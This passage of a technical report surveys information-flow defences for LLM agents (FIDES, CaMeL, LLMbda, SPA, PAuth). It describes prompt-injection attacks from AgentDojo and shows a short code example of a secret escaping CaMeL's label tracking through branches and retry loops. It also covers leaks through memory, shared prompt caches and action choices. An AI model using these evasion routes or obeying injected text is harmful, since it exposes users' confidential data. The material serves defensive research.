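In an ordinary program, software can track the data in each variable, so `salary / 10` inherits the salary's label but a greeting that uses only the colleague's name does not. This tracking doesn't work inside a language model, because any word it writes may depend on any word in its context. Costa and colleagues therefore treat the model as one opaque step and give its whole output the combined label of everything it has read. This correctly labels the allowance and the remark about the grade limit.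 But if the manager then asks the same session to order sandwiches for ten people, the order also gets the salary's label, and the host refuses to send it to the caterer.

The spread of a sensitive result's label to later calls is known as label creep. If a single agent makes 20 tool calls, and the sensitive result is equally likely to come from any of them, then on average 10.5 of the calls either fetch that result or run after it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of agents to test how much better organisation could help. Splitting the work among more agents reduced the share of labelled calls, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. However, splitting the work can make the number of connections to monitor grow with the square of the number of agents. Labels still spread even when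 every pair of agents that needed to share data had a direct link. The simulation ran no language model and had no way to lower a label, so it shows a tendency but doesn't predict the rate in practice.

Costa and colleagues mention but do not use a more permissive method, which is to look for the messages that influenced a reply and regenerate the reply from those alone. The new reply then needs only the labels of those messages.

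### FIDES: results in variables

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that keeps restricted data out of the context in the first place. A request about the colleague's salary would run like this:

1. The agent calls the payroll tool. The result has a more restrictive label than the context, so FIDES stores 61,400 in its own memory and shows the model only a name, such as `#get_salary_0`.
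2. The model can use that name as an argument to another tool. FIDES inserts the real figure just before the call and checks its label against the tool's policy.
3. If the model needs to learn something about the hidden value, it can put a question to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
4. The planning model can open a variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label.

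The planning model can also require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit, so a policy that would reject free text may accept it. An attacker who controls an email could flip the answer but could not use it to pass on an instruction.

The proof that accompanies FIDES covers explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy means that, for any given sequence of tool calls, secret data does not flow directly into public outputs. It does not cover what an observer learns from the sequence the agent chose. Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any publicly visible call after a call that might have read a secret.

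They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Ma and Schmid also used, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces. On an ordinary agent without checks, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES's variables but no label checks, 21 did. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The security thus came from the checks, and the variables recovered some of the usefulness that the checks had cost:

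| Tasks completed without an attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four workplaces, while the ordinary agent with checks completed 42%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap grew to about 16 points.

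The test provides stronger evidence about injected instructions than about confidential data. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the attacks in advance. They also created variables only for untrusted data, not confidential data. The zero shows that planted text could not trigger forbidden actions, but the test did not measure how well the planning model would work if every salary were hidden from it.

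### CaMeL: the plan comes first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by fixing the plan before any data arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For the finance team's question, the plan might be:

```
salary = get_salary("e-2207")
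limit  = get_grade_limit("e-2207")
answer = salary > limit
send_email("finance@corp.example", answer)
```

An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. When a step requires reading free text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a policy written as a Python function checks those records before each tool call. Here `answer` depends on the salary, so the interpreter refuses to email it to the finance team. Planted text can change a value that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

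Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found ways for a secret to escape this tracking. One is a variant of a problem that computer scientists described in the 1970s. In terms of the salary, it looks like this:

```
flag  = True
above = True
if salary > 60000: flag = False
if flag: above = False
if above: send_email("finance@corp.example", "yes")
```

If the salary is 61,400, the third line sets `flag` to false and gives it the salary's label, so the program skips the assignment in the fourth line. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on a branch that runs, so `above` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the salary is 48,000, `above` becomes false and no email goes out. The finance team learns the answer either way, although the program never copies a secret value into a public variable.

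The second gap appears when a plan fails, because CaMeL tries again in an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter, where labels don't apply. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about the secret, and a loop that repeats the attempt with different questions can reveal the rest. A planning model that follows the manager's request has little reason to write such programs, so both gaps matter mainly if an attacker can influence the plan.

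Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a programming language for agents, to close these gaps. A proof checker has verified that LLMbda programs satisfy a form of noninterference, including programs that a model writes during the run. The theorem doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes, and it depends on developers labeling data sources correctly and putting checks on sensitive tools.

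### Security and completed tasks in 2026

Researchers published several comparisons in 2026. The completion figures in this table come from runs without attacks.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, full AgentDojo, run by Ma and Schmid | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| SecureClaw, same test | 4 of 629 | 59 of 97 |
| CaMeL with policies, banking tasks, run by Garby and colleagues with GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
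| Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, same tasks and model | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. The 2026 runs by Ma and Schmid and by Garby and colleagues support the claim about attacks, but in both, CaMeL completed well under half the tasks with its policies on. Without the policies, Garby and colleagues' version completed 32 of 48 tasks. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own, and Ma and Schmid had to adapt CaMeL's software, but the teams reached their results independently.

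The security figures also need careful reading, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking test, the attack needed a step that an honest plan would never include. Fixing the plan in advance generally defeats those attacks without any labels. Both successful attacks on Randori came from one task, in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a text file specifies and the attacker has changed the file. Randori lets a plan mark chosen untrusted data as trusted, and the plan for this task did so. Removing that option blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from paying a genuine bill from a file.

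*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to agents that reuse results from earlier requests. In the paper's example, an agent fetches an invoice with a false account number on Monday, and the harm occurs when it pays the invoice on Tuesday. SPA stores each result with its label and gives later planning steps only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". Attacks succeeded in none of the standard AgentDojo tests and in 0.2% of tests in a version with linked requests. Label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% in the standard tests and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the linked version. Most of the loss came from ordinary tasks that require the agent to act on outside information.

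*APPA* (2026) reports higher completion rates, between 64.2% and 91%, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. When an action is blocked, the system searches for a permitted route through steps that administrators registered in advance. The tests used different tasks, some of them the developers' own, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those above. Zero successes in 1,320 runs is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% for similar attacks.

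### PAuth: a value tied to its calculation

Labels restrict where a value may go but do not establish that the agent calculated it correctly. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, address that problem with a system called PAuth, in which the user's task itself authorises the calls needed to carry it out. Suppose the manager signs the task "pay employee e-2207 a relocation allowance of one tenth of her salary":

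1. Every server involved receives the signed text. A language model on the relocation company's server translates it into code, and ordinary software extracts the one call that server should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice:

```
relocation.pay("e-2207", payroll.get_salary("e-2207") / 10)
```

2. The agent requests the salary. The payroll server returns it in a signed envelope that pairs the value 61,400 with the expression `payroll.get_salary("e-2207")`.
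3. The agent asks the relocation server to pay 6,140 and attaches the envelope.
4. The relocation server verifies the payroll server's signature, divides 61,400 by ten and compares the result with the request. If the agent had asked for 6,141, or named another employee, the server would have asked the manager for explicit approval.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them by changing an amount, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It allowed all 100 tasks after the researchers rewrote the vague ones, but only 71 as originally worded. The other 29 left out details or referred to a file, so the servers could not work out the exact call and asked the user. The test set favours clear instructions. The security also depends on each server's model translating the task correctly, which it did in every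 case.

PAuth protects the payment but discloses the colleague's salary to the relocation company, which receives it inside the envelope. Sharma and colleagues argue that in a similar banking example the recipient could work out the figure anyway. That holds when the allowance is a tenth of salary, but not for every formula. If the allowance were a tenth of salary up to a maximum of 5,000, the payment would reveal only that the colleague earns at least 50,000, while the envelope would still contain the exact salary of 61,400.

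PAuth does not separate sessions either. Sharma and colleagues state that it authorises an agent, not a specific session, so the agent could replay an authorised call from another session unless the server prevents it.

### Memory, caches and training

A result can also reach another session without a tool message, most directly through long-term memory, where many agents save notes for later conversations. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million and, three days later, retrieves it while drafting an operations report. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that traced leaks between users to a pooled memory search, which returned one user's entries to another.

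*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) measured how leakage builds up, using 300 user profiles and up to ten turns in each of 80 sessions. Without filtering, agents with memory ended up leaking more personal information than agents without it, for every model tested. In a pilot with eight people, the researchers could infer more about every participant when memory was on, even though they had told participants not to state any of the attributes being inferred. Filters reduced the leakage but made the agents' answers worse. The experiment covers what accumulates about one person, so it doesn't measure how often notes reach a different user.

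Prompt caches are a less obvious way for a result to leak. To save computation, AI companies store the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The second prompt then usually gets a faster reply, so someone who sends a guess can learn from the delay whether another person recently sent the same text. In tests of one common serving program, *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that response times for cached and uncached prompts differed more than fourfold. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found that seven companies shared caches among all their customers.

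Companies have since separated their caches by account, but shared credentials can undo this. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. Fahey then sent the same kind of requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many customers' prompts under its own account. One customer's prompts hit another's cache in every test at Groq and in 4.8% of tests at OpenAI, according to the token counts those providers return. Timing showed that sharing also occurred at Fireworks. The caches were separate again when customers supplied their own provider keys. The cause is the same as when a tool server receives many users' requests under one service account.

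A cache attack on the salary would be difficult, because the cache matches prompts from the beginning. To test a guess of 61,400, the attacker would first have to reproduce everything the host program had placed before the salary. The attack is more realistic when a host starts every payroll session with the same instructions and question.

Training is a third possible route. If a company trained a later model on saved transcripts, the salary could in principle appear in a stranger's session. No published study seems to have traced a tool result along this route, so its importance is unknown. Labels would let the company leave restricted transcripts out of the training data.

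### Checking a reference before the host opens it

Binding and tracking meet in systems that keep results in variables. The name `#get_salary_0` is a handle, so the host program can check each use before it inserts the salary. Like SecureClaw's gateway, it might keep a record with each reference:

```
#get_salary_0
  value:      61400
  session:    payroll-review
  principal:  u-305
  readers:    {manager, HR}
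  source:     payroll server
```

When a model proposes a call that contains the name, the host checks that the call comes from the payroll-review session, that the session still acts for user `u-305`, and that everyone who will receive the value is on the list of readers. The first two checks are the kind of binding that PKCE inspired, and the third is information-flow control. If a web page led the manager's trip-planning session to use the name, the principal would be correct, but the session check would stop the call. The reader check would stop the payroll session from sending the value to the relocation company, which the session check would allow.

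As with task IDs, a verifier adds little when a single host program keeps these records. If several host programs share a separate store of results, the store could require a per-call secret or a signature made with a session key before releasing a result.

With references, the quarantined model can write the summary, but its text inherits the salary's label, so the host won't send it to the department head. A tool can compare the salary with the limit or divide it by ten, but the host will withhold those results too. Someone with the authority to release them must then decide whether the finance team may have the yes-or-no answer and whether the relocation company may have the allowance. An approved exception like this is called declassification. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes its purpose as making necessary exceptions to noninterference explicit and auditable.

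That decision requires work that few companies have done: labeling the data sources, writing a policy for each tool and approving the exceptions. Each question to a quarantined model adds delay and cost. Models also make mistakes with references. In the FIDES tests, GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or opened data it didn't need, which then restricted the rest of the session.

### Choices that depend on the secret

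An agent can reveal a hidden value through what it does next. Suppose the company requires a director's approval for any salary above the grade limit, here 60,000, and the agent calls `request_approval` only in that case. The technician who reads the tool names in the log learns that the colleague earns more than 60,000, although no call contained her salary. Explicit secrecy permits this leak. The host could prevent it by making the call for every employee and letting the approval system discard the unnecessary requests, but doing this at every branch is impractical in most workflows.

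The host can limit the leak by counting the bits revealed. If an observer can distinguish *n* possible actions, one choice reveals at most log2(*n*) bits. A choice among eight tools gives up to three bits, so six well-designed choices could reveal as much as the seventeen yes-or-no comparisons that determine a salary. A policy that approves each small answer separately will miss this, so the host has to keep a running total for each secret. That total has to carry over between sessions, because the same observer may see several.

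Counting does not cover free text. The planning model in a reference-based system never reads the salary, so its wording can't carry the patterns that Fairoze and colleagues detected. But any paragraph written by the quarantined model might carry them, because that model does read the salary. The host can stop the salary from leaking this way only by withholding such text from people who aren't allowed to see the salary, or by restricting the quarantined model to a short list of fixed answers.
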